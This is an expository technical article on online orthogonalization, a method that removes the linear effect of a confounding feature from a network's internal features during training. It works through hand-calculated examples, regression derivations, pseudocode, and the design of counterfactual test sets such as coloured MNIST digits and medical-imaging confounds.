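# Online orthogonalization: blinding a neural network to a confounding feature while it trains

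## What it means to blind a network to a feature

Online orthogonalization is a method for training a neural network not to rely on a feature it should ignore. The feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data, but for reasons that will not hold once the network is in use. At every training step, a linear regression estimates the part of the network's internal signals that the feature can predict, and the network uses only the remainder. Statisticians have long done much the same when they "adjust for" variables such as age and sex. Most work applying this approach to neural networks concerns images, many of them medical.

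In *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024) coloured the 0s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, so that every 0 in the training data was red and every 9 was green or blue. A network can do very well on these images without learning anything about shape, because every red digit is a 0. On test images where both digits were randomly green or blue, the network got little more than 50% right, about what guessing would achieve.

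Real data can have the same structure. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, trained a network to diagnose HIV infection and mild cognitive impairment from brain scans, and pooled scans from three sources to get enough data. One source, a large Alzheimer's study, supplied scans of 229 healthy people and 397 with cognitive impairment, but none of people with HIV. Scanners and scanning protocols leave traces in an image, so a network that detects that study's traces can rule out HIV without using anything about the brain. This behaviour is called shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other such cues, including hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution, and demographic attributes that correlate with how common a disease is.

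### The parts of a network, and the confounding feature

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers. An image enters as a grid of pixel values. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these values and applies an activation function, a simple non-linear rule, to each sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a non-linear rule between layers, the whole stack could compute only weighted sums of the input. The resulting numbers are the layer's features, which become the next layer's input. In a digit classifier, one early feature might be large where the image has a vertical edge, and another where it has a lot of red. The final layer produces the prediction.

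Training sets the network's weights. The network makes predictions for a mini-batch, a small group of training examples (128 images in the red-digit experiment), and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers, called labels. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next mini-batch. This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a right answer from bad ones, so if using redness lowers the loss, the weights shift toward using it.

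"Feature" also has an everyday sense, meaning a property of the example itself, such as the colour of a digit or the age of a patient. A confounding feature, written X, is a feature in this sense that correlates with the label in the training data but should not affect the prediction. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, a brain-imaging study, adds the condition that the confounding variable must be deducible from the input, as the participants' sex and recruitment site were in that study. A network that receives only the image cannot use a variable that leaves no trace in it, however strongly that variable correlates with the label.

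*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target in the sample differs from its association in the population on which the model will be used. Suppose women score higher than men on some clinical scale in the training sample. Under this definition, sex is a confound if that difference is an accident of recruitment, but not if the same difference exists among the patients the model will serve, even though sex visibly changes the scans. Rügamer and colleagues apply their correction more widely, to "protected" features such as race, where using the feature may be objectionable even if its link with the label is real. Either way, a person has to decide whether a feature should count, since the training data alone cannot settle it.

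Testing whether a network relies on X requires a counterfactual test set, in which the training link between X and the label no longer holds. The green and blue 0s are an example. Images held out from the original training data would not work, because their 0s are red too.

### Subtracting the feature from inside the network

Rügamer and colleagues describe their treatment of the digits as blinding the network to the colour red. They correct a layer's features for each mini-batch before the next layer receives them, and leave the images unchanged. For each feature, a linear regression on X finds the part that the redness of the images predicts, and the correction subtracts it. Only the residual features go on to the next layer. The operation is an orthogonal projection, where "orthogonal" means that the residual features have no linear relation with X.

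For a yes-or-no feature like redness, a regression with an intercept predicts one average for the red images and another for the rest. Suppose one of the network's features averages 5 over the red images in a batch and 1 over the others. Subtracting the prediction brings both averages to 0 but leaves the differences between images within each group unchanged. Later layers can still use those differences, which may well relate to shape.

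Online orthogonalization reruns the regression at each training step, because the features change whenever the weights do. It is called "online" because the weights develop with the correction in place. Post-hoc orthogonalization applies the projection only once, after training.

"Blind" overstates the effect, because the subtraction removes only what a linear regression can predict. Rügamer and colleagues caution that orthogonality does not imply statistical independence, so some dependence on X could persist. In the example above, the feature's average would be the same for red images as for the others, but its values might vary more among the red images, and that difference in spread would still indicate the colour.

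*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) draws on earlier work on protected attributes to point out that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it, and that weakening the encoding does not guarantee that the model will transfer fairly to new data. The study therefore measures separately how easily one can recover the scanner from a model's features and how well the model performs on a new scanner. Blinding tries to reduce a network's reliance on a feature by removing some of the encoding, so a weaker encoding is decent evidence of less reliance, but not proof.

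### Why not delete the feature from the input?

For the digits, deleting the colour would be the better remedy. Converting the images to greyscale removes it completely and requires no regression. But the conversion has to add the three colour channels equally. The usual formula gives green more weight than red and red more than blue, so the red 0s would have a brightness that identifies them.

Medical images have no separate channel for age, race or scanner type that could be deleted. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task generally thought impossible for human experts. On chest X-rays from datasets the networks had not trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The researchers then degraded the images to find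 where the information was. The AUC was still 0.74 to 0.80 after they added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 after they blurred the images. When they divided the picture into nine parts and kept only one, the result was in most cases almost the same as for the whole picture. The networks still beat chance at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels. The researchers found no single region or level of detail that could be removed to hide race, and any change drastic enough to hide it would presumably hide the disease as well.

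The scanner is, if anything, harder to remove. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans from six sites to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid of blocks, each more than a centimetre across, and fed the block values to a simple linear classifier. It identified the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for identifying the person's sex from the same shrunken scans was only 0.33. The site signal is therefore present in the coarsest properties of the image before any network processes it, and a network trained on the scans will have it available.

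One could still run the regression on the image's pixels. Lu and colleagues argue that this suits images badly, because a linear model of separate pixels cannot represent how neighbouring pixels combine. The same pixel can hold part of a stroke in one image and background in the next. Later layers compute something closer to "a loop" or "an enlarged ventricle", and a regression is more likely to capture how these features relate to X.

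Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*. Their networks classified children's sex from 10,686 brain scans. Stage of puberty was the confounding feature, because the girls were further along than the boys. To measure how strongly the networks' features still depended on puberty, the researchers used the squared distance correlation (dcor²), which runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1.

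| Treatment | dcor², boys | dcor², girls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Regression on pixels | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Regression on features, MDN | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| Regression on features, R-MDN | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Regression on the pixels had no measurable effect. Regression on features doesn't always help either. MDN (third row), the layer that Lu and colleagues introduced, also works on features, but it left more dependence than no treatment at all. Shah and colleagues attribute this to MDN needing larger batches than the 128 scans that fitted in memory. How well the regression is estimated seems to matter at least as much as where it is applied.

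### What the practitioner has to know beforehand

The method requires a named confounding feature and its value for every training example. For the digits, X is a single column of ones and zeros marking whether each digit is red. Age would be a column of numbers, and scanner type would be a set of yes-or-no columns, one per scanner. In an experiment on recognising actions in video, Lu and colleagues used one such column for each of the 50 most frequent background scenes. They point out that this information often comes with a dataset, as patient records do with medical scans, and that an existing model can sometimes supply it when it doesn't.

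A feature that nobody has thought of stays in the network. Rahbar's experiments suggest that correcting for one confounder does little to remove another. After the effects of age, sex and diagnosis were removed from the features of three brain-scan networks, the site score in the deep layers kept at least 95% of its value. Rügamer and colleagues list the need to know the feature as a limitation of their method. Removing an unknown bias would require learning what the feature is at the same time, and then judging whether it is a bias.

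### Where the method came from

The subtraction is much older than neural networks. Udny Yule published an early form of the algebra in 1907. In 1933 Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh settled a dispute among economists about time trends by proving that removing the trend from each series beforehand gives the same coefficients as including the trend in the regression. By the time of Rao and colleagues' paper, "regressing out" age and sex from each image feature was standard practice in brain imaging. In that paper's two experiments, however, one with sex as the confound and one with scanning site, no method of dealing with the confound predicted more accurately than a model that ignored it.

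Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, put the projection inside a network as an "orthogonalization cell". Their model added a neural network to an ordinary regression, and the cell was meant to keep the model interpretable by preventing the network from absorbing effects that belonged to the regression. A year later, Lu and colleagues used the same operation to counter bias. Their layer, Metadata Normalization (MDN), estimates the regression from mini-batches and can follow any convolutional or fully connected layer. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) introduced P-MDN, which learns the regression coefficients along with the network's other weights so that it can handle small batches.

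Rügamer (2023) coined the name "online orthogonalization" for the orthogonalization cell in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*. Rügamer showed that the cell slows training and makes each prediction depend on the other examples in the batch, and proposed the post-hoc version instead. The 2024 paper with the red digits extended the theory to models with non-linear activation functions and to the grid-shaped features of convolutional layers. In 2025, Shah and colleagues added R-MDN, which updates the regression recursively as each example arrives so that it can follow a confounding feature whose distribution shifts over time.

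## Computing the correction on a batch of images

Every version of the method, from the orthogonalization cell to R-MDN, builds on an ordinary least-squares regression. The regression predicts the network's features from the confounding feature, because the aim is to correct the features rather than to predict an image's colour from them.

### From a regression to a projection

Suppose a batch contains n images and a layer computes q features for each. The matrix F holds these features, with one row per image and one column per feature. X also has one row per image, and it has a single column when redness is the only confounding feature.

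The regression looks for weights B that bring XB as close to F as possible, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives (with Xᵀ for X with its rows and columns swapped)

Xᵀ(F − XB) = 0.

Solving for B gives the correction coefficients:

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀF.

XB is then the part of the features that X predicts. Subtracting it leaves the residual features R:

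R = F − XB = (I − P)F, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves F unchanged. P is an n × n matrix that depends only on X, so the same P applies to all q features. *deepregression* (2021), a paper on software that combines networks with ordinary regressions, calls P the "hat matrix" and I − P the "annihilator matrix". Lu and colleagues call I − P the residualization matrix.

To check that no linear effect remains, run the same regression again with R in place of F:

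(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀR = (XᵀX)⁻¹(XᵀF − XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀF) = (XᵀX)⁻¹(XᵀF − XᵀF) = 0.

The new coefficients are zero, apart from rounding error. Rügamer and colleagues extend the proof to predictions. If the next layer forms a weighted sum of the residual features, Rγ, regressing that sum on X gives the coefficients (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀRγ, which are also zero for any weights γ. Later layers therefore cannot restore a linear effect of X by taking weighted sums of the residual features, though their non-linear rules may bring back information about X.

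The proof covers only the images in the regression. Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee for related methods of removing a concept from a model's features holds on the sample used for fitting, but not automatically on new data.

### Eight images by hand

An example training batch has eight digits, four red 0s followed by four 9s in green or blue. X is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). One of the layer's features, from a filter that responds to the red channel, has the values (4, 6, 5, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0).

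XᵀX is the number of red images, 4. XᵀF is the sum of the feature over those images, 24. The correction coefficient is 24/4 = 6, which is the feature's average over the red images. The correction subtracts 6 from each red image's feature value and leaves the others unchanged, giving (−2, 0, −1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). The red values now add up to zero, so regressing the corrected feature on X gives a coefficient of 0/4 = 0.

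Another filter responds to straight strokes, which a 9 usually has and a 0 doesn't. Its values are (2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 7, 6, 6) and average 3 over the red images. The same calculation therefore gives (−1, 1, 0, 0, 5, 7, 6, 6), and a new regression on X again gives zero.

But the next layer can separate the red images from the others with a single cut-off, because all the red images have values of 1 or less and all the others have values of 5 or more. The correction has made the colour easier to read, because it increased the difference between the two groups' averages from 3 to 6.

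The problem is that a regression on this X has no intercept. It has to predict zero for every image whose X is zero, so it cannot touch the non-red images. The remedy is a constant column, a column of ones next to the redness column. With it, the calculation for the stroke filter becomes

XᵀX = [8 4; 4 4], XᵀF = (36, 12), B = (6, −3).

The regression now predicts 6 for a non-red image and 6 − 3 = 3 for a red one, leaving a residual of (−1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which averages zero in both groups. The constant column changes nothing for the red-channel filter, because the non-red images already averaged zero, so checking the code on that filter alone would not reveal that the column was missing.

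Centring X (subtracting its average from every entry) also works. The redness column becomes ½ for red images and −½ for the others. The coefficient is again −3, and the correction adds 1.5 to the feature's value for each red image and subtracts 1.5 for each of the others. Both groups then average 4.5, the feature's original average over the whole batch. Centring the features but not X does not work, as the table shows for the stroke filter.

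| Correction | Red images | Other images | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 3 |
| X alone | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 6 |
| X alone, features centred | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X with a constant column | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| X centred | 3.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 3.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0 |

### Two meanings of "no linear influence"

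All the corrected rows in the table except the last satisfy XᵀR = 0 for the redness column, which is all the proof guarantees. Practitioners usually want zero covariance, meaning that the feature does not tend to be higher or lower when X is higher. The two conditions coincide if X includes a constant column or if its columns average zero. Otherwise, a feature can satisfy XᵀR = 0 and still have a large covariance with X.

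*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's features, shows why covariance is the condition that matters. For a concept that consists of categories, such as red and not red, it proves that three statements are equivalent:

- Every feature has zero covariance with every category.
- Every category has the same average features.
- No linear classifier with an intercept can predict the category better than a constant guess.

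Network layers normally have intercepts, so the next layer is such a classifier. The residual from X alone fails all three conditions, even though its regression coefficient is zero.

Without a constant column, the result also depends on the arbitrary choice of whether X marks the red images or the others, though both codings carry the same information. If X marks the images that are not red, the regression always predicts zero for the red ones. The red-channel filter averages zero over the non-red images, so it keeps its original values of (4, 6, 5, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the correction leaves the feature that carries the colour most directly unchanged. With a constant column, both codings give the same residual.

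Methods differ in how they treat the constant term. Shah and colleagues include "a bias of 1" as a column in their confounder matrix, while Lu and colleagues' formula mentions no constant. *deepregression* can project out the intercept but doesn't by default, on the grounds that an intercept is hard to interpret in such models. However, that software uses the projection to keep regression effects interpretable, not to hide a feature.

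Rügamer and colleagues leave the constant out because they do not want to penalise the model for an intercept, so X for the red digits has one column. They call this column the colour red, but their overview of the datasets lists red as the reference category, which is normally coded as zero. Their derivations for models with an intercept centre the predictions in one place and X in another. In the eight-image batch, only centring X closes the gap. Anyone reimplementing the experiment should probably add the constant column and check the group averages directly.

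### Convolutional layers

In the red-digit experiment, the correction comes after the first convolutional layer. This layer slides each filter over the image and records a response at every position, so its output for a batch is a four-dimensional array, or tensor, indexed by image, row, column and filter. The layer has eight filters, each 3 × 3 pixels. If the filters stay inside the 28 × 28 image, each has 26 × 26 positions, and the layer produces 5,408 numbers per image.

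Rügamer and colleagues show (their Corollary 6) that the same projection works here if it acts along the image dimension:

R = (I − P) ×₁ F.

The symbol ×₁ means multiplication along the first dimension of the tensor. In practice, one flattens each image's 5,408 numbers into a row, applies I − P to the resulting matrix, and restores the original shape. The proof rewrites the tensor as one long vector and the regression as a block-diagonal system with a copy of X in every block. Since the blocks don't interact, each combination of filter and position has its own regression. All of them share (XᵀX)⁻¹, so the computer has to calculate it only once per batch.

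Each filter gets a separate regression at each position, because subtracting one shared coefficient everywhere can add colour information where there was none. Suppose that on red images the red-channel filter averages 8 in the middle, where the digit is, and 0 in a corner, where the background is black. On other images it is 0 in both places. Separate regressions subtract 8 in the middle of the red images and 0 in the corner. A shared coefficient would be 4, so the red images would average 4 in the middle and −4 in the corner after the correction, and the corner would now differ between red images and the others.

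### Categories, ages and several features at once

Correcting for more than one feature adds columns to X but doesn't change the formula. For a feature with several categories, such as scanner type, each category except one gets a column of ones and zeros. The remaining category is the reference, which needs no column of its own because X already has a constant column. For example, Rügamer and colleagues use four columns for chest X-rays: one for age, one for male sex, and two for Black and White patients, with Asian patients as the reference category.

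X can instead have a column for every category and no constant column. The category columns add up to a column of ones, so a constant column would be redundant and XᵀX would have no inverse. The residual is the same as with a reference category and a constant column.

With a continuous confounding feature such as age, leaving out the constant column can create a link that did not exist before the correction. Suppose three patients are 60, 70 and 80 years old and a network feature is 5 for all of them. A regression line without an intercept has to pass through zero at age zero, so it slopes upwards and predicts 4.23, 4.93 and 5.64. The residuals are 0.77, 0.07 and −0.64, which fall steadily with age even though the original feature did not vary with it. With a constant column, the line is flat and all three residuals are zero.

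The regression has to include all confounding features together. If age and sex are correlated in the batch, removing age first and then sex can bring back part of the age effect, because the sex correction shifts men and women by different amounts and their average ages differ. A joint regression leaves residuals with no linear relation to either.

Even then, the correction removes only effects that X has columns for. A single age column removes a straight-line trend but not a U-shaped one. As *deepregression* notes, removing the separate linear effects of several variables does not remove their interactions. A feature could be high for young women and old men and low for everyone else, yet be unrelated to age or sex alone. Columns for age squared and for the product of age and sex would deal with these cases.

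Each extra column lets the regression fit more accidental patterns. Using 50 columns in a batch of 256 images would remove about a fifth of the variation in a feature unrelated to any of the columns. If there are as many independent columns as images, the regression fits every feature perfectly and leaves nothing for the next layer.

Errors in X also make the correction incomplete. Suppose the fourth image in the eight-image batch, the one with the value 9, is wrongly recorded as not red. With a constant column in X, the correction then reduces the gap between the truly red images and the others in the red-channel filter only from 6 to 3.6. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, describe the same problem in comparing two sets of learned features. If one set contains only a noisy version of some signal in the other, regression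 leaves part of that signal in the residual.

### When the confounding feature coincides with the label

The stroke filter's average was 3 for the red images and 6 for the others, but the red images are all 0s and the others are all 9s, so the gap probably comes from the digits' shape. The regression cannot separate the effect of colour from that of digit, because in this batch they are the same column of numbers, and no coding of X can fix this. Removing everything that red predicts linearly also removes every average difference between 0s and 9s, including the useful ones.

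For less extreme cases, Lu and colleagues add the label y to the regression as another predictor:

F = Xβ_X + yβ_y + R.

The correction then subtracts only Xβ_X, the part that belongs to the confounding feature once the label is accounted for, and passes R + yβ_y to the next layer. This keeps average differences between the classes, but if X and y are correlated, regressing the corrected features on X alone will usually still give a nonzero coefficient. The method also needs some images that break the pattern, such as a red 9 or a green 0. In the training digits, the color and label columns are identical, so XᵀX has no inverse and the data cannot determine how much of the gap belongs to each.

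### The calculation in code

The code uses the correction coefficients, two numbers per feature, to get the same result as P without building it. P would be small for a batch of 128 images, but it would have about 141 million entries for all 11,872 training images in the red-digit experiment.

```
function correct(F, X):
    n = number of images in the batch
    G = reshape F to n rows          # one row per image
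    C = [column of ones, X]          # add the constant column
    B = solve (CᵀC) B = CᵀG          # correction coefficients
    R = G − C B                      # residual features
    return R in the original shape of F
```

Here X must not already contain a column for every category. The batch also needs at least as many images as C has columns, and no column of C may be a linear combination of the others. If a batch has no images from one scanner, for instance, that scanner's column is all zeros and the equation for B has no unique solution.

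Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, compute the same residual differently for a credit-risk model that adds a network to a logistic regression. They include the constant column in C and factor C into a triangular matrix and a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. P is then QQᵀ, and the residual is G − Q(QᵀG). This avoids forming CᵀC, which can magnify rounding errors when C's columns are nearly redundant.

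### Projecting across images or across features

I − P multiplies F from the left, so it combines values from different images. It subtracts the average over all the red images from each red image. Much of the work on concept erasure, including *LEACE*, instead multiplies F by a projection from the right, which combines the features of a single image. These methods find a direction in feature space that carries the concept and remove each image's component along it.

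The eight images show the difference. On average, the red-channel and stroke filters give (6, 3) for red images and (0, 6) for the others. The two averages differ along the direction (6, −3). Removing that direction from each image leaves only one combination of the two filters, the red-channel value plus twice the stroke value:

(8, 14, 11, 15, 10, 14, 12, 12).

Both groups average 12, so no linear classifier with an intercept can predict which of these images are red better than a constant guess. But the layer now has one usable number per image instead of two, whereas the projection across images keeps both filters. Losing one direction would matter much less in a layer with hundreds of features.

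The projection across images needs the value of X for every image it corrects. A projection across features needs X only to find the direction, and then works on new images whose colour nobody has recorded. *LEACE* derives the projection across features that changes the features least. This projection rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions, projects them, and then undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that simply removing a fixed direction is the special case in which the features already average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

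A blog post by the research group EleutherAI on a variant called Oracle LEACE proves that knowing X for every example allows an even smaller change. The best possible correction is the regression residual plus a constant that preserves each feature's average, which is the result of centring X in the table above. The post also warns against training deep networks on features corrected in this way. The regression residual depends directly on X and can carry traces of it, whereas a fixed projection across features uses only the features and so cannot add information about the concept. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the corrected data were often better at recovering the concept than networks trained on the original data.

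## Building data that reveal reliance on the feature

Ordinary held-out data rarely contain enough examples that break the training data's link between the confounding feature and the label, so researchers usually have to construct a counterfactual test set.

### The red-digit experiment

An MNIST image has one brightness value per pixel. Rügamer and colleagues coloured the digits by copying these values into the red, green or blue channel and setting the other two channels to zero. They made the training 0s red and the training 9s green or blue, and coloured all the test digits green or blue. They used all of MNIST's 0s and 9s, with 11,872 images for training and 1,989 for testing.

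The network is small. The output sizes below assume that the filters stay inside the image.

| Layer | Settings | Output per image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour image | 28 × 28 × 3 |
| Convolution | 8 filters of 3 × 3, ReLU | 26 × 26 × 8 |
| Orthogonal projection | Corrected network only | 26 × 26 × 8 |
| Convolution | 16 filters of 3 × 3, ReLU | 24 × 24 × 16 |
| Max pooling | 2 × 2 | 12 × 12 × 16 |
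| Dense | 64 units, ReLU | 64 |
| Output | 1 unit, sigmoid | 1 |

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all its inputs, and the sigmoid turns the final sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

Both networks trained on mini-batches of 128 images for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Rügamer and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images, about 2,370, for validation, and stopped training early if 25 epochs passed without an improvement on those images.

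The uncorrected network is probably not guessing, even though its test accuracy is little more than 50%. A network that has learned "red means 0, anything else means 9" will classify every test image as a 9, because none of them is red. It will get all 1,009 of the 9s right and all 980 of the 0s wrong, for an accuracy of 50.7%. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit would distinguish this rule from guessing.

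The corrected network did better. Rügamer and colleagues conclude that it learned to focus on the content of the image, but they show the accuracies only in a plot and give no number for the improvement.

### What happens when no test image is red

In their published description, Rügamer and colleagues don't specify how the correction works at test time or whether X marks the red images or the others. They mention the colour information only as an input to the projection during training. For prediction, one could rerun the regression on each test batch, apply coefficients stored during training, or skip the correction.

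The choice affects what the second convolution receives. In the eight-image example, the stroke filter averages 3 for 0s and 6 for 9s. Suppose it responds only to shape, so recolouring the digits doesn't change these averages. The table shows the averages after the correction, with the 0s first, for a test batch with equal numbers of both digits.

| Columns of X | Training | Test, regression rerun | Test, stored coefficients |
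|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Not red | 3 and 0 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −3 and 0 |
| Constant and red | 0 and 0 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −3 and 0 |

Skipping the correction gives 3 and 6 in every case. In a rerun regression, the red column contains only zeros and removes nothing.

None of these options gives the second convolution the same averages in testing as in training. If X marks the images that are not red, correcting the test images gives the 0s the lower average, although they had the higher one in training, so weights that used this filter would favour the wrong digit. The test accuracy of a corrected network can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its reliance on colour, and anyone repeating the experiment should report which version they used.

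### Why validation accuracy misleads

Because the validation 0s are red too, a network that relies only on colour classifies all the validation images correctly. A network that relies only on shape can at best equal that score, and will probably get a few untidy digits wrong. Choosing the network with the higher validation accuracy can therefore favour colour but not shape.

Early stopping has the same weakness. Colour is easy to learn, so the validation loss can approach zero within a few epochs, and learning about shape after that barely lowers it. The problem affects every setting a practitioner tunes on these images, including whether to use the correction at all.

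*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained object detectors on images of buses and trucks in which colour was correlated with category to varying degrees. As the bias level rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias but fell by 21% on unbiased ones. Testing only on biased images would therefore have favoured the detectors that relied most on colour.

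Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for handling unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the trained models. When they compared nine existing algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), this comparison showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The 2026 paper introduces a benchmark that uses the same data splits, tuning procedure and model selection rule for nine methods that combine several types of input.

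For the digits, one can easily recolour the validation images green or blue and use them for early stopping. With real data, one has to set aside some of the scarce counterexamples for validation and keep the rest for the final test.

This remedy uses some knowledge of how the test data differ from the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns against such leaks because the test data are supposed to represent unseen conditions. The objection is weaker here because online orthogonalization already requires the practitioner to name the confounding feature. But a comparison is fair only if every method, including the uncorrected network, uses the same counterfactual validation images. Also reporting results under ordinary validation would show how much the choice of validation data affected them.

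### Perfect or partial correlation

In the red-digit training data, colour matches the label perfectly. The test is severe because no training image favours shape over colour as a cue. The perfect match also rules out the version of the correction that keeps differences between the classes.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) divides such data into groups, one for each combination of feature and label. The digits have four groups: red 0s, red 9s, other 0s and other 9s. Two of these are empty in training if the feature and label are perfectly correlated. With a partial correlation, every group has at least a few images, as in most real datasets, which allows comparison with methods that need examples of each combination.

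The best-known dataset with a partial correlation is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They built it in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels.
3. Colour images with label 1 red and those with label 0 green, but swap the colours for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.

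With the flipped labels, shape alone gives the right answer only 75% of the time. Colour gives it 80% of the time in the first training set and 90% in the second, so a network that minimises its training errors will use colour. In the test set, colour gives the right answer only 10% of the time.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
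| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The dataset was designed to test invariant risk minimization, a method for training a model to predict in a way that holds equally in both training sets. The method does not require a record of each image's colour, but the strength of the correlation must differ between the training sets.

That requirement makes the method sensitive to how the digits are coloured. In one experiment, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours of its own, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one training set and 40 to 60 in the other. Invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary training, while a network given greyscale images solved the task perfectly. Because no two labels shared a colour, colour predicted the label perfectly in both training sets, so comparing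 them gave no evidence that colour was unreliable.

The red digits have the same property. A perfect correlation therefore favours a method that receives X over one that has to infer the problem from the data. A comparison of the two should also include data in which the correlation is imperfect.

### Removing the link or reversing it

Rügamer and colleagues' test set removes the link between colour and label, whereas Colored MNIST reverses it. Reversal reveals reliance on colour more clearly because it causes a larger drop in accuracy. Suppose a network classifies a share c of the images by colour and the rest correctly by shape. On their green and blue digits, classifying by colour always gives 9, which is wrong about half the time, so accuracy is about 1 − c/2. On a reversed test set of red 9s and green or blue 0s, classifying by colour is always wrong, so accuracy is 1 − c. If c is 0.2,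 the network scores about 90% with the link removed and 80% with it reversed.

A score far below 50% is also easier to interpret than one near 50%, which could come from reliance on colour or from a network that fails on unfamiliar images, such as green 0s. Failure on unfamiliar images is unlikely to explain the 17.1% on Colored MNIST.

Removing the link in the test data usually resembles real use more closely than reversing it. A new hospital may have a scanner that was absent from the training data, but it is unlikely to reverse the old relation between scanner and disease. A reversed test set can also overstate how well a network performs if the network has overcorrected and now treats red as evidence against a 0, because it would do well on red 9s by using their color.

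A test set with equal numbers from all four groups guards against both problems if one reports the accuracy for each group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* reports the accuracy of the worst group, which would be 0% for a network that relies entirely on colour, even though its average accuracy would be 50%. Rügamer and colleagues' test set contains no red images, so it cannot be used to check how the corrected network classifies a red 9.

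A test set that reverses the link between feature and label is a poor check for reliance on the feature if the training data contain a similar reversal. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), several methods trained on versions of Colored MNIST did poorly when the link between colour and label was reversed at test time. Adding another training set with the usual link hardly helped. Adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy, but only because the new set supplied a colour rule that also worked on the test images.

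One can also vary the strength of the feature gradually. Shah and colleagues tested networks on synthetic images in which the confounding feature ranged from fully present to absent. The uncorrected network's accuracy fell sharply as the feature disappeared, while R-MDN's stayed level. Level accuracy is the desired result only if it is also high, since a network that guesses has level accuracy too.

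### Synthetic data with a known ceiling

A researcher who generates the images can calculate the best accuracy a network can reach without the confounding feature. A network that scores higher is relying on the feature, so no counterfactual test set is needed to detect this.

Lu and colleagues generated two groups of 1,000 images, each 32 × 32 pixels with four blurred spots. One number, A, sets the intensity of two spots on a diagonal and is the legitimate cue. Another number, B, sets the intensity of a third spot and is the confounding feature. Both numbers are random values between 1 and 4 in the first group and between 3 and 6 in the second.

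An A between 3 and 4 could come from either group. A third of the images fall in this range, and a network that uses only A has to guess on them, so its best possible accuracy is

1 − ⅓ × ½ = 83.3%.

If A and B vary independently within each group, a network that uses both has to guess only when both fall between 3 and 4, which raises the ceiling to

1 − ⅓ × ⅓ × ½ = 94.4%.

The uncorrected network reached 94.1%, so it was using B almost as fully as possible.

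Shah and colleagues built on this idea with synthetic data that arrive in five stages. The distribution of the confounding feature changes between stages in one dataset, the distribution of the legitimate cue changes in another, and both change in a third. They measured the average distance between a network's accuracy and the ceiling at each stage, so accuracy above the ceiling is penalized as much as accuracy below it. For the uncorrected network, this distance was 0.18 to 0.28, depending on the dataset.

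A score at the ceiling is weaker evidence than a score above it, because a network that uses B but has learned A badly could also score 83.3%. Distances from the ceiling also do not show whether a network scored above or below it. Testing the same network on images with the link removed would resolve both uncertainties.

### Resampling real data

Synthetic images are much simpler than medical scans, but resampling creates a confounding feature in real data by choosing which examples go into the training set.

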